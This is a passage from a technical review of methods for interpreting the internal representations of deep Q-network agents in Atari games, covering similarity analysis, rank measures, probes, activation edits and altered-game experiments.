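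The most relevant recent evidence on DQNs uses similarity scores instead of maps. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained a DQN and a PPO agent with the same hidden layers to find the goal in a maze, and measured how similar each agent's activations were for pairs of places before and after training. The DQN came to represent places similarly if they were equivalent under the maze's symmetries, even though only 62 per cent of those pairs shared a best action. PPO came to represent places similarly if they had the same best action. A third agent learned values, like the DQN, but from its own current play, like PPO. It showed the same pattern as the DQN, which suggests that the learning objective matters more than how the agent collects its data.

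Equivalent places in this maze also have the same value, so the result is consistent with a layer organised by return. It does not show that the DQN discarded all other information, because similar activations can still differ in ways that a probe could detect.

Halvagal and colleagues also tested trained Pong agents on frames and their top-to-bottom mirror images. As in the simplified Pong example, a DQN cannot represent such frames identically when they require opposite moves, but their equal state values can still lead it to represent them similarly. The DQN's activations were slightly more similar for mirrored frames than for random pairs, while PPO's were not. Since PPO played from the same kind of pixels, this difference is unlikely to come from the images alone. The effect was much weaker in Pong than in the maze. Halvagal and colleagues think this may be partly because each convolutional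 filter covers only a small part of the screen.

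## Tracking what is lost from the pixels to the Q-values

A probe or a t-SNE map usually describes a single layer. To see where a DQN loses information about the game, researchers have to compare its layers with one another, with the pixels and with the true state. They can do this by measuring the distance between any two frames in each representation and comparing those distances. They can't compare the layers unit by unit, because the layers differ in size and no unit in one layer corresponds to a particular unit in the next.

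Each layer computes its activations only from the layer before it, so the network can lose information about the frame on the way to the Q-values but can't add any. A later layer may still represent a variable in a format that is easier to read, even though the layer contains less information overall.

### Comparing layers by the distances between frames

Representational similarity analysis is a method from neuroscience. The researcher runs the same frames through the network and, for each layer $l$, computes the distance between the activations $h_i$ and $h_j$ for every pair of frames. A common choice is one minus their correlation:

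$$D^{(l)}_{ij} = 1 - \mathrm{corr}\left(h^{(l)}_i, h^{(l)}_j\right)$$

This gives one table of distances per layer, called a dissimilarity matrix. The researcher makes another from the annotated state, for example from differences in the ball's position, and then correlates the entries of any two matrices. The usual measure is the Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the distances. For $m$ pairs of frames without ties, it is

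$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a pair's two ranks.

Suppose a small ball is at heights 10, 20, 40 and 80 in frames A, B, C and D, and nothing else on the screen changes. The layer's distances in the table are invented.

| Pair | Difference in height | Rank | Distance in the layer | Rank | Pixels that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 8 |
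| B–C | 20 | 2 | 0.3 | 3 | 8 |
| A–C | 30 | 3 | 0.2 | 2 | 8 |
| C–D | 40 | 4 | 0.6 | 5 | 8 |
| B–D | 60 | 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 8 |
| A–D | 70 | 6 | 0.9 | 6 | 8 |

Four of the layer's ranks are off by one, so $\rho = 1 - 24/210 = 0.89$. The pixels give no order, because two frames differ in eight pixels whenever their four-pixel balls don't overlap, however far apart the balls are. Yet the pixels show the ball's height exactly. The analysis therefore tests whether a layer arranges frames as the state does, not whether the state can be decoded from the layer.

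### Three games, four layers

The main study of this kind on DQNs is *Using deep reinforcement learning to reveal how the brain encodes abstract state-space* (2021). Cross, Cockburn and colleagues scanned the brains of six people playing Pong, Enduro and Space Invaders, and used DQNs as a model of what the brain might compute. They trained one network of the 2015 design on each game, then fed it the frames from the human games.

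For Pong, they annotated the two paddles' positions and the ball's horizontal and vertical position and velocity. They kept every twentieth frame and left out pairs of frames from the same day. Leaving out these pairs matters because neighbouring frames are similar in any layer, which also produces strands on a t-SNE map.

The Spearman correlation with the annotated state was 0.058 for the pixels, 0.53 for the third convolutional layer and 0.55 for the last hidden layer. The first convolutional layer closely resembled the pixels, with a correlation of 0.9 between the two. So most of the reorganisation happens between the first and third convolutional layers. The step from the third convolutional layer to the last hidden layer hardly changes the correlation with the state, although in theory it could lose the most information.

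This correlation is some of the best evidence that a DQN's last hidden layer is organised around the positions and speeds of objects. But it is one number for all six variables, so it doesn't show whether the layer represents the opponent's paddle as well as the ball. Cross and colleagues also don't report the same correlation for the Q-values. Since the Q-values depend on the ball and the paddle, they would probably resemble the annotated state to some extent, and the hidden layer's correlation is evidence against the return-only hypothesis only to the extent that it exceeds theirs.

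The study also lacks an untrained network for comparison. Each unit in the third convolutional layer covers 36 by 36 pixels, so two balls 20 pixels apart share no pixels but affect some of the same units. Part of the rise from 0.058 to 0.53 may come from this overlap, which exists before training.

In Space Invaders, the first layer's correlation with the pixels was 0.91, and the last hidden layer's was −0.16. The arrangement of frames changes drastically between these layers, but Cross and colleagues did not annotate this game's state, so the correlations don't show which variables survived. Their network was also mediocre at the game. They report an average score of about 910 points, against 1,976 for the DQN of 2015.

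In Enduro, a driving game, all four layers were highly similar. Cross and colleagues suggest that the interesting differences may be within layers rather than between them.

### Weather, invaders and a scoreboard

Enduro is useful for studying irrelevant information because its colours change completely as day turns to night and the weather shifts, while the driving stays much the same. Cross and colleagues found that the mutual information between these conditions and the first principal component of the pixels was 1.70, close to the maximum of 1.81, so the conditions account for much of the variation on the screen. The mutual information between the conditions and the players' left and right moves was zero.

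In Enduro, the last hidden layer's distances between frames were similar to the first layer's. They should differ greatly if the last hidden layer had discarded the weather, so the similarity suggests that a good deal of the weather gets through. Cross and colleagues also checked each of the 64 filters in the third convolutional layer, and acknowledge that most still retained information about nuisances like the weather. They point out that the DQN's objective does not explicitly reward ignoring them.

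Their second nuisance variable, the number of invaders left in Space Invaders, is less convincing. It had almost no relation to whether players moved left or right, with mutual information of 0.07, but it can still matter for the return. In Mnih and colleagues' map of the same game, values changed with the number of invaders, so representing that number should help a DQN estimate them. Even Enduro's time of day may matter for the return late in the day, because the game ends if the player hasn't passed enough cars by the day's end.

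In Enduro, once a player has passed the required number of cars, flags appear on the scoreboard and the game gives no more reward until the next day. The network detected the flags and predicted zero reward. Information from a few pixels at the bottom of the screen had reached the Q-values because it predicted the return. The zero predictions made the Q-values useless for the brain study, so Cross and colleagues pasted the same scoreboard into every frame.

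### A paddle that fades without reward

The weather in Enduro is always present, so it can't show what happens to one object when its importance changes. *An Initial Attempt of Combining Visual Selective Attention with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Zhang and Ballard, 2018) examines such a change in Catch, a toy game on a black-and-white grid of 20 by 20 pixels. A one-pixel ball falls one row per step, and the agent slides a three-pixel paddle along the bottom. After 20 steps, the agent gets a reward of 1 if it has caught the ball and 0 otherwise.

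One experiment used a DQN trained without its first convolutional layer, which the small screen made unnecessary. The test images had the ball at the top left and the paddle at different places. Averaging the 64 feature maps of the last convolutional layer gave a picture that looked like a blurred version of the screen, with both ball and paddle visible.

Next, they changed the training. With a discount factor of 0, the paddle became much fainter. With all rewards set to 0, it disappeared.

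Both results fit the return-only prediction. At a discount factor of 0, a Q-value is the next step's expected reward, so the paddle matters only at the very end of each fall. Without reward, nothing on the screen matters for predicting return. The network probably lost information about the paddle because its initial, random Q-values depended on the paddle and training had to remove that dependence. Something similar may have happened to the PPO agent that never scored in Montezuma's Revenge.

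However, Liu and colleagues only looked at pictures and did not train a probe. A probe might still decode the paddle's position from activity too faint to see in an average of 64 maps.

### Counting the directions a layer uses

These comparisons need annotated variables or a game simple enough to inspect by eye, but other measures can be computed from the activations alone. The best known of these is the *effective rank*, roughly the number of independent directions that a layer uses.

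The researcher stacks the activations for a batch of frames into a matrix $\Phi$, with one row per frame, and computes its singular values $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots \geq \sigma_n$, which measure how strongly the rows extend along each of $n$ perpendicular directions. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, count the directions needed to reach 99 per cent of the total:

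$$\mathrm{srank}(\Phi) = \min\left\{k : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i} \geq 0.99\right\}$$

Two other definitions are common. One is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values, after scaling them to sum to 1. The other, the *participation ratio*, uses the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the activations' covariance matrix:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

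The three measures can disagree widely. For a layer whose activations average zero and whose singular values are 60, 30, 9.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the srank is 3, because the first three values add up to 99.5 per cent of the total. The entropy version gives 2.5. The participation ratio is only 1.5, because it uses the eigenvalues, which are proportional to the squares of the singular values and so give more weight to the strongest direction. A rank from one paper can't be compared with a rank from another without checking which formula each used.

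Kumar and colleagues trained DQNs offline, on a fixed set of recorded play, and tracked the srank of the last hidden layer. The srank fell after an initial learning period, and in Atari games it often ended between 20 and 100, out of 512. Performance usually deteriorated too. Using four times as much data didn't prevent the fall in srank. In online training, the srank fell faster when the network was updated more times per step of play.

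They blamed bootstrapping, which means training the network on targets that include its own earlier estimates. When they trained a value network on observed returns instead, the rank did not collapse. Restarting the network from new random weights before every round of fitting did not help as long as the targets were bootstrapped.

Their theory explains this with a simplified model of fitting. In each round, the network reproduces a fraction $g/(g+c)$ of each component of its targets, where $g$ measures how easily it learns that component and $c$ is a constant. With $c = 1$, it reproduces 90 per cent of a component with $g = 9$ and 50 per cent of one with $g = 1$. The next round's targets include this partial copy, which the network again reproduces only in part. If the components don't mix, ten rounds leave 35 per cent of the first and 0.1 per cent of the second. New rewards enter the targets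 each round, but everything the network learns about the more distant future comes through this repeated copying.

### What later work made of rank collapse

*An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022) tested the link between rank and performance on a much larger scale. It also found that higher-rank networks played better when the comparison was limited to one algorithm and a narrow range of settings, but the relationship disappeared and almost reversed with more models and a wider range of settings. Some networks with a collapsed rank played as well as the best, and some high-rank networks played badly.

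In Asterix and Gravitar, rank and score were strongly correlated for networks with rectifiers but not for those with the smooth tanh function. Switching from rectifiers to tanh raised the final rank by about 67. Since both kinds of network bootstrap, Gulcehre and colleagues concluded that bootstrapping alone can't explain the collapse. The late collapse was associated with large numbers of rectifiers that always output zero.

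Gulcehre and colleagues also found that the rank of an offline DQN typically drops within a handful of updates, sometimes to a single digit, while the network learns simple behaviour. The rank then rises as the network learns to play well, and in some runs it collapses a second time, often along with the score. In Ms. Pac-Man, the network went through all three phases. In Ice Hockey, where the recorded play was poor, it never left the first. The early drop did no harm, and they speculate that it happens because the network stops relying on irrelevant parts of the picture.

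Recent results are just as mixed. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the srank of a baseline DQN rose during online training, from about 107 to 119 out of a possible 128. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) reports that an agent that plans with a learned model of several Atari games lost both rank and performance, but that agent isn't a DQN. Researchers still use srank, for example in *Plasticine* (2025), a benchmark for research on why networks lose their ability to learn.

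Rank gives only a loose bound on how much of the game state survives. An offline network with a rank of 100 uses many more directions than its Q-values require, which is at most 18. Even a rank of 20 leaves ample room for Pong's six labels. But one variable can take up several directions if the network encodes it along a curve, and a small object can sit in the last 1 per cent that the srank excludes. A fall in rank shows that the layer has become less varied, but not whether it has lost relevant information, such as the clock or the ball.

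### Six properties of a trained network

*Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning* uses six measures instead of a single number. Among them, *sparsity* is the share of units that are inactive on an average frame. *Orthogonality* is high when different frames produce activations in unrelated directions, and *non-interference* is high when learning about one state does little damage to the estimates for others. *Dynamics awareness* is high when a state's representation is closer to its successor's than to a random state's.

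*Complexity reduction* measures how much of the work of computing values the representation has already done. It starts from the average ratio of value difference to distance in the layer, over all pairs of states:

$$L_{\mathrm{rep}} = \text{average of } \frac{|V(\phi_i) - V(\phi_j)|}{\lVert \phi_i - \phi_j \rVert}$$

A low ratio means that values change smoothly across the layer. The property is $1 - L_{\mathrm{rep}}/L_{\max}$, where $L_{\max}$ is the largest ratio in any of the representations compared.

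*Diversity* bears most directly on the return-only hypothesis. It is high when states with similar values have different representations. If $d_v$ and $d_s$ are the differences in value and in representation, each divided by its maximum, then

$$\text{diversity} = 1 - \text{average of } \min\left(\frac{d_v}{d_s + 0.01},\ 1\right)$$

Suppose two states differ by 0.1 in value. If they also differ by 0.1 in the layer, the ratio is 0.91 and the pair contributes little diversity. If they differ by 0.5 in the layer, the ratio is 0.20.

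The researchers trained Rainbow agents on the default versions of Freeway, Space Invaders and Breakout, and compared them with untrained networks. Training cut $L_{\mathrm{rep}}$ from 4.18 to 0.03 in Freeway, from 6.91 to 0.23 in Space Invaders and from 6.03 to 0.23 in Breakout. The ratio depends on the scale of the activations, which reward training does not fix, so the size of these large drops can be misleading.

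Sparsity and orthogonality also increased substantially. Diversity increased only slightly, but a network that merged states of equal value should have become less diverse than an untrained one. The measurement stops at the convolutional layers, so it does not show what happens in the last hidden layer.

Dynamics awareness rose in Freeway and fell in the other two games, where the untrained networks already scored fairly high.

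The six measurements were meant to explain *transfer*, which is whether a representation learned on one task helps with another. In the Atari tests, the researchers froze the convolutional layers and trained the rest of the network on other versions of the same game, such as Freeway with trucks and heavier traffic. These agents generally learned faster than ones trained from scratch. The frozen layers must therefore contain more than the values of the original task, though the versions are similar enough that the same objects usually matter.

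In a larger experiment with DQNs in a small maze, researchers trained 150 representations with one goal location and tested each on 173 goal locations. Representations from standard networks with rectifiers helped when the new goal was close to the old one, but often did worse than learning from scratch when it was far away. Among these networks, low complexity reduction and low diversity went with poor transfer. The best representations had high complexity reduction and moderate values of most other properties. Adding a training task, such as reaching several imaginary goals, improved the rectifier networks, as one would expect if reward for a single goal had made them too specialised.

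None of the representations transferred when the new Q-values had to be a linear function of them. A standard DQN computes its Q-values as a linear function of its last hidden layer, so that layer may be the hardest part of the network to reuse.

### Expert Pong from untrained filters

In the Atari transfer tests, agents with frozen random convolutional layers generally failed to learn within 10 million frames. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Norton, 2026) tested such layers in PPO agents trained for much longer. Each agent had the DQN's three convolutional layers, followed by two trainable hidden layers of 64 units. The convolutional layers were frozen at their random starting weights in some agents and trained in others. The table shows six Pong agents trained with gradually introduced sticky actions. A unit in the first hidden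 layer counts as active if its average activation exceeds 0.01, and the participation ratio is calculated from the output of the second hidden layer.

| Convolutional filters | Active units | Participation ratio | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5 | 9.6 | 14.1 |
| Untrained | 7 | 11.7 | 18.4 |
| Untrained | 11 | 13.7 | 18.7 |
| Trained | 64 | 29.1 | 14.4 |
| Trained | 64 | 11.4 | 20.6 |
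| Trained | 64 | 12.6 | 20.5 |

Two of the agents with untrained filters reached expert level with 7 and 11 active units, while the one with 5 did not. When Norton silenced the active units, every agent lost 21–0. In the original deterministic game, another agent reached expert level with only three active units. Three numbers can't linearly encode Pong's six labels unless the labels are largely redundant, so a policy-gradient agent can play excellently without a linearly readable game state in that layer. This makes the low probe score of the PPO agent that won 21–0 more plausible.

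In Breakout, trained filters gave a lower effective dimension than untrained ones. With sticky actions, the participation ratio was 3.6 for an agent with trained filters and averaged about 10 and 14 for two groups of agents with untrained filters. Norton suggests that trained filters can supply the same few signals to many units, whereas the units in a frozen network depend on whatever distinct signals the random filters provide.

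However, the figure of 3.6 comes from one agent. Tested without sticky actions, the same agent had a participation ratio of 8.9, close to the average of 9.5 for agents with untrained filters. The agents also differed greatly in skill. With sticky actions, the agent with trained filters scored 298, while the two groups with untrained filters averaged 61 and 55. In Pong, expert agents had similar participation ratios whether or not their filters were trained. The Breakout result suggests that reward can compress a policy-gradient network, but it doesn't show that this happens generally, and it is not direct evidence about DQNs.

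The Pong result supports a firmer conclusion about the random-network baseline, whose probe scores are often high. Untrained filters can pass on enough of the game state for expert play, so a trained network that only matches the baseline may still represent most of what the game requires.

The baseline also depends on the network's random initial weights. In one set of Norton's Pong experiments, only about a quarter of the frozen networks learned to play at all, and changing the output layer's initial weights changed which ones did. A probe score from a single untrained network could therefore be misleading, so researchers should test several and report the spread. They should also probe the same layer as in the trained network, because information that survives three random convolutional layers may be harder to read after a random fully connected layer.

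## Testing whether the agent uses a decoded variable

Suppose, as an invented example, that a network's last hidden layer has only two units. The first holds the ball's horizontal position, from 0 at the left edge of the screen to 1 at the right. The second holds the number of lives left. The paddle is in the middle of the screen, and the output layer computes

$$Q(\text{left}) = 0.9 - 0.8\,h_1 + 0\,h_2, \qquad Q(\text{right}) = 0.1 + 0.8\,h_1 + 0\,h_2$$

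A linear probe decodes both variables perfectly, but only the ball's position affects the Q-values.

| Activations | Ball | Lives | Q(left) | Q(right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.25 | 3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Ball's position edited | 0.75 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Lives edited | 0.25 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

In a real network, variables are spread over many units, and it is harder to tell from the weights which variables matter. Researchers can still make the same comparison by changing either how the network encodes a variable or the variable itself in the game, then observing how the agent responds.

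### Editing the activations

A linear probe for the ball's position predicts $w \cdot h + b$ from a layer's activations $h$. Scaling $w$ to length 1 gives a direction $\hat{w}$. The researcher shifts the activations along it,

$$h' = h + \alpha \hat{w}$$

and runs the rest of the network on $h'$. This raises the probe's prediction by $\alpha \lVert w \rVert$. If $w$ has length 0.5 and the aim is to encode a ball 10 pixels further right, $\alpha$ has to be 20. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) sizes its edits in this way, so that the probe reads roughly the value that a changed situation would have.

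If the agent uses the ball's position, the edit should change its Q-values as a real movement of the ball would, with the value of "right" rising relative to "left". A change in the Q-values is not enough evidence by itself, because a large edit in almost any direction will change them. The edit should also have more effect than random edits of the same length.

For a DQN's last hidden layer, a researcher can calculate the effect directly, because the output is linear:

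$$\Delta Q(a) = \alpha\, w_a \cdot \hat{w}$$

where $w_a$ holds the output weights for action $a$. In a space of 512 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{512} \approx 0.04$ with $w_a$. If the probe's direction has a cosine of 0.3, its edit moves the Q-value about seven times as far as a random one. (Activations usually vary along far fewer than 512 directions, so random edits confined to those directions are a stricter control.) In earlier layers, the shift passes through rectifiers, and the researcher has to run the network to measure its effect.

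An edit that has no effect doesn't prove that the network ignores the variable, because the probe may have found the wrong direction. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show how this happens. If the activations have variance $\sigma_v^2$ along one of their principal components and covariance $\text{cov}_{vf}$ with the variable, a ridge probe trained on $n$ frames gives that component the weight

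$$\frac{\text{cov}_{vf}}{\sigma_v^2 + \lambda/n}$$

where $\lambda$ is the penalty on large weights. Suppose one component has variance 1 and covariance 0.5, while another, which the network ignores, has variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.5 and 10, so the edit goes almost entirely along the ignored component. With $\lambda/n = 0.01$, the weights are 0.495 and 0.099.

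Emneby and colleagues found this problem in a small transformer and in the language model Llama-2-7B. In the small transformer, the unpenalised probe decoded its target more accurately than the ridge probe, but editing along its direction left about 110 times as much error in the network's output. In Llama, editing a person's birth year along the unpenalised direction had no effect, while editing along the ridge direction roughly halved the error. They chose the ridge penalty that gave the best edits, which favours the ridge probe, but the gap is very large.

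*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar separation in language models. Editing features that were important for the probe but not for the model's output changed the probe's reading without changing the model's behaviour.

An edit can also succeed for the wrong reason. If two variables nearly always change together, a probe trained to read one may partly read the other, and the edit will change both.

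*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) applies this kind of test to an agent that is not a DQN. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a grid. The researchers trained probes to predict which way the agent would later leave each square, edited the activations to change those predictions, and counted how often the agent's action changed to match. On difficult levels, the edits had an effect only when they were large enough to raise the probe's output to a chosen value, and not when the researchers just added the probe's weights to the activations.

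### IRIS and DIAMOND

IRIS and DIAMOND, the frame-predicting networks that Zhang probed, are *world models*, not agents. IRIS compresses each frame into 16 tokens from a vocabulary of 512 and predicts the next tokens with a ten-layer transformer. DIAMOND generates the next frame by removing noise from an image. Zhang trained ridge probes on 10,000 frames per game. The table gives the $R^2$ of the probe on the best layer for Breakout.

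| Input to the linear probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Untrained network | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |

The game's score and the paddle can both be decoded from raw pixels, so only decoding of the ball can show an effect of training, and the very low baselines make that effect look larger than it is. In IRIS, most of the improvement comes from the part that turns frames into tokens, where the ball's horizontal position has an $R^2$ of 0.83, and the transformer adds only 0.02 to this.

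Zhang tested whether IRIS uses the variables decoded from its sixth transformer layer in Breakout by shifting that layer's activations along the probe directions and measuring the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and new predictions of the next token. The correlation between the size of the edit and the divergence was 0.97 for both of the ball's coordinates and for the paddle. Zhang concludes that the network uses these representations.

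However, the correlation would probably be just as high for directions that have nothing to do with the ball. For small edits, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the shift,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx c\,\alpha^2$$

where $c$ depends on the direction. For many evenly spaced values of $\alpha$ starting from zero, the correlation between $\alpha$ and $\alpha^2$ is itself 0.97, whatever the value of $c$. What would distinguish the probe's direction is an unusually large $c$, and Zhang reports no random directions for comparison.

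The effects on the ball were also small. At $\alpha = 40$, the divergence was about 0.002, equivalent to changing a 50–50 prediction to 53–47. For the paddle, it was 0.033, equivalent to a change from 50–50 to roughly 63–37. Zhang suggests that the model relies more on the paddle, but a shift of 40 may represent a much larger movement of the paddle than of the ball.

KL divergence also measures only how much the prediction changed, not whether IRIS now predicted a ball further to the right. A better test would decode the predicted frame and locate the ball in it. Even a positive result would apply to a frame predictor, which has to represent the ball to draw it, whereas a DQN has to represent the ball only as far as it affects the Q-values.

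### Changing the game

A researcher can avoid probes by changing a variable in the game, letting the game draw the new screen, and comparing the agent's response with the correct one. The agent's preferred action should reverse if the ball moves to the other side of the paddle, but should usually stay the same if only the displayed score changes.

Some labelled bytes in the console's memory cannot produce such a change. In Pong, two bytes hold the opponent's paddle position. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) presents a set of altered Atari games. Its experiments found that changing byte 50 has no effect, because the game ignores the new value and overwrites it on the next step, while changing byte 21 moves the paddle. Either byte could supply a label for a probe, but only byte 21 is useful for an intervention.

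A bad response to an altered game is harder to interpret than a good one, because the altered game may be harder or the new screens may be unlike anything in training. The best experiments therefore include a reference, such as people playing the same altered game or an agent trained on it.

### A Q-network in an altered Amidar

*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee et al., 2018) tested value-based agents on Amidar, a game in which the player earns points for travelling along each line segment of a grid for the first time and has to avoid five enemies. The researchers rebuilt the game so that they could change its state directly. They then trained a DQN with several later improvements until its score levelled off, after about 50 million actions.

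They then started the agent in states that obey the game's rules but could never have occurred in training. They also trained a separate agent on each of these versions to see whether the versions themselves were harder.

| Change at the start of the game | Score of an agent trained on that version, as a share of the original agent's normal score |
|---|---|
| One extra line segment | 94% |
| Player starts in a random place | 90% |
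| One to four segments already filled | 77% |
| One enemy moved up to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
| One to four enemies removed | 14% |

The original agent did worst when some segments were already filled or the player started elsewhere. It mostly stood still, and often lost without completing a single segment. In one example, filling just one segment cut its reward by an order of magnitude, although this brought the level closer to completion. The agents trained on these two versions did well, so the versions can't be much harder. (The 14 per cent for removed enemies is a poor reference, because even the agent trained on that version failed.)

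The agent chose bad actions in these states and also consistently overestimated their value. In the normal game, its value errors were small and roughly balanced around zero.

Witty and colleagues also measured how far the network's last-layer activations for the new states were from those for its training states. The distances were greatest for the two changes that did the most harm. If the network had discarded the filled segments and the player's position, the activations should have stayed close to those from training. The changes seem to have reached the last layer without leading to sensible actions, so a variable can affect a DQN's choices without the DQN using it correctly.

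The original Amidar is deterministic, so the agent could score well by memorising a route. Training with 50 random actions at the start of each game nearly doubled the reward in all the altered versions. Longer training slightly reduced the reward in those versions, even though the agent's score in the normal game improved.

### Checking saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the parts of a screen that most affect a network's output. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims about agents that researchers had based on such maps. Forty of them offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. One explanation, from Zahavy and colleagues' Seaquest study, was that the agent mistook a diver for an enemy. Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear what could prove this false.

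They tested three explanations themselves, using agents trained with A2C, a policy-gradient method, so their results are not evidence about DQNs.

In Breakout, the maps highlighted the tunnel through the bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, moving the bricks sideways should have moved the highlighting with the tunnel. Instead, the highlighting faded when the bricks moved left and grew stronger when they moved right, and mirroring the ball and paddle as well didn't restore it. The highlighting therefore depended on the tunnel's location, but the test didn't measure where the agent hit the ball.

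The second test did measure behaviour. In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player, so the researchers changed it during play. They fixed it, counted it down from 3,000, reset it to zero at intervals or replaced it with random numbers, and averaged the results over 50 samples of the first 1,000 steps. These changes reduced the agent's reward to differing degrees, mostly because it died early. The agent's play therefore depended on the displayed score, even though the score should have no bearing on where to go. One explanation they considered is that the agent used the score to look up its place in a memorised route.

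The saliency maps stayed much the same whether the agent played well or badly, and the correlation between the change in reward and the change in the score's saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27.

The third explanation was that the agent watches enemies that come close. Moving enemies nearer or further away had almost no effect on their saliency, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.04. This undermines the explanation, but the agent may still have avoided nearby enemies.

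### Following the opponent's paddle

In Pong, the built-in opponent follows the ball. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured a correlation of more than 99 per cent between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. An agent can therefore estimate the ball's height from the paddle's. A probe could likewise predict the ball's height accurately even if the network encoded only the opponent.

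The researchers noticed this shortcut in an agent that chose its actions with a readable decision tree. The tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. They then tested ordinary PPO agents, which learn from pixels, in a version of Pong where the opponent still played but was invisible. The agents' scores fell to the level of random play. Delfosse and colleagues report similar drops for DQN agents.

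An agent can learn Pong without the shortcut of relying on the opponent. The decision-tree agent learned to play both the normal game and the version with the invisible opponent when it was retrained without the opponent in its list of objects.

A gentler change keeps the opponent visible but makes it stand still while the ball travels towards the agent. The agent still has to meet the ball in the same place, so its correct response doesn't change. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of agent on this version. They report each agent's score as the average of the middle half of its results, and final scores in Pong range from −21 to 21.

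| Agent | Type | Normal Pong | Opponent stands still |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | value-based | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | value-based | 5 | −13 |
| i-DQN | value-based | 19 | −18 |
| MDQN | value-based | 20 | −16 |
| PPO | policy-gradient | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | policy-gradient | 9 | 6 |

The DQN and three later variants, C51, i-DQN and MDQN, all went from winning the original game to losing heavily on the altered version. In the HackAtari experiments, a PPO agent trained on the altered version scored 18.1, so the altered game is not hard to win.

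This is the clearest evidence that DQNs depend on the opponent's paddle to decide how to move, but it doesn't prove that they ignore the ball. An agent that scores −15 still wins about six points, while random play scores about −20. The agents may combine both cues and fail when the two conflict.

To separate the cues, a researcher would need to place the ball and the opponent independently. They could compute $Q(\text{up}) - Q(\text{down})$ for each combination, then measure how much it changes when only the ball moves and when only the opponent does. The difference should change mainly with whichever object the agent relies on.

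### Games made easier

Blüml and colleagues tested agents on 32 changes to 17 games. They designed most of the changes to make the game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. They also had about 130 people each play one of 15 games. Each person practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the normal and altered versions for 15 minutes each. On the altered versions, average human scores rose in 13 games and fell in two, Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man, while most agents' scores fell sharply. Added difficulty therefore can't explain most of the agents' drops.

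The DQN's results varied much more than a general label such as "brittle" would suggest.

| Game and change | DQN, normal game | DQN, altered game |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout: all bricks red | 123 | 144 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball red | 123 | 4 |
| Bowling: player shifted | 34 | 36 |
| Freeway: all cars black | 27 | 10 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved by one pixel | 4,173 | 1,314 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved by three pixels | 4,173 | 475 |
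| Seaquest: no enemies | 5,916 | 268 |
| Star Gunner: flying enemies stand still | 59,269 | 235,031 |

In Breakout, recolouring the bricks had no clear effect on the agent's performance, but recolouring the paddle and ball left it almost unable to play. The agent evidently needed those two objects and recognised them partly by their shade.

The DQN lost about two thirds of its score in Space Invaders when the shields moved by one pixel, a change that should matter little to play. Its results varied so widely that the 95 per cent intervals for the original and shifted versions almost touch, but the larger drop at three pixels is clear. The exact position of the shields must therefore affect the network's outputs, which wouldn't happen if the network kept only what good play requires. IMPALA's score fell only from 11,514 to 8,252 with the three-pixel shift. IMPALA differs from the DQN in both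 network and algorithm, so the comparison can't show which of them helped.

Some drops in score are weak evidence that an agent relies on shortcuts. Without enemies, Seaquest gives points only for rescuing divers, so an agent that learned to score by shooting has no targets and scores low. This fits the earlier t-SNE result, in which a DQN's last hidden layer seemed to separate states with and without a diver, although the agent played as if divers were worthless. But the low score mainly shows that the agent never learned to earn the reward for rescuing them. Kangaroo without its monkeys and coconuts is similar. In the HackAtari experiments, PPO scored zero there even when it trained on the altered version, so its zero after normal training can't be attributed to a faulty representation.

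### Combining the two kinds of edit

Changing a variable in the game shows whether it affects the agent's choices, but not where the network encodes it. Editing activations tests a particular encoding, but the researcher needs to know what effect the edit should have. A researcher can combine the two methods by checking whether the edit affects the agent's choices in the same way as the corresponding change in the game.

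In the simplified Pong example, the ball is heading above the paddle in position A and below it in position B. Suppose the paddle is in the same place in both. After creating both positions in the game, the researcher records their activations, $h_A$ and $h_B$, and gives A the value that B has along the probe's direction:

$$h' = h_A + \left(\hat{w} \cdot h_B - \hat{w} \cdot h_A\right)\hat{w}$$

Emneby and colleagues used this kind of exchange on Llama, swapping values between the names of people born in different decades. One advantage is that the network itself produces every edited value along the probe's direction.

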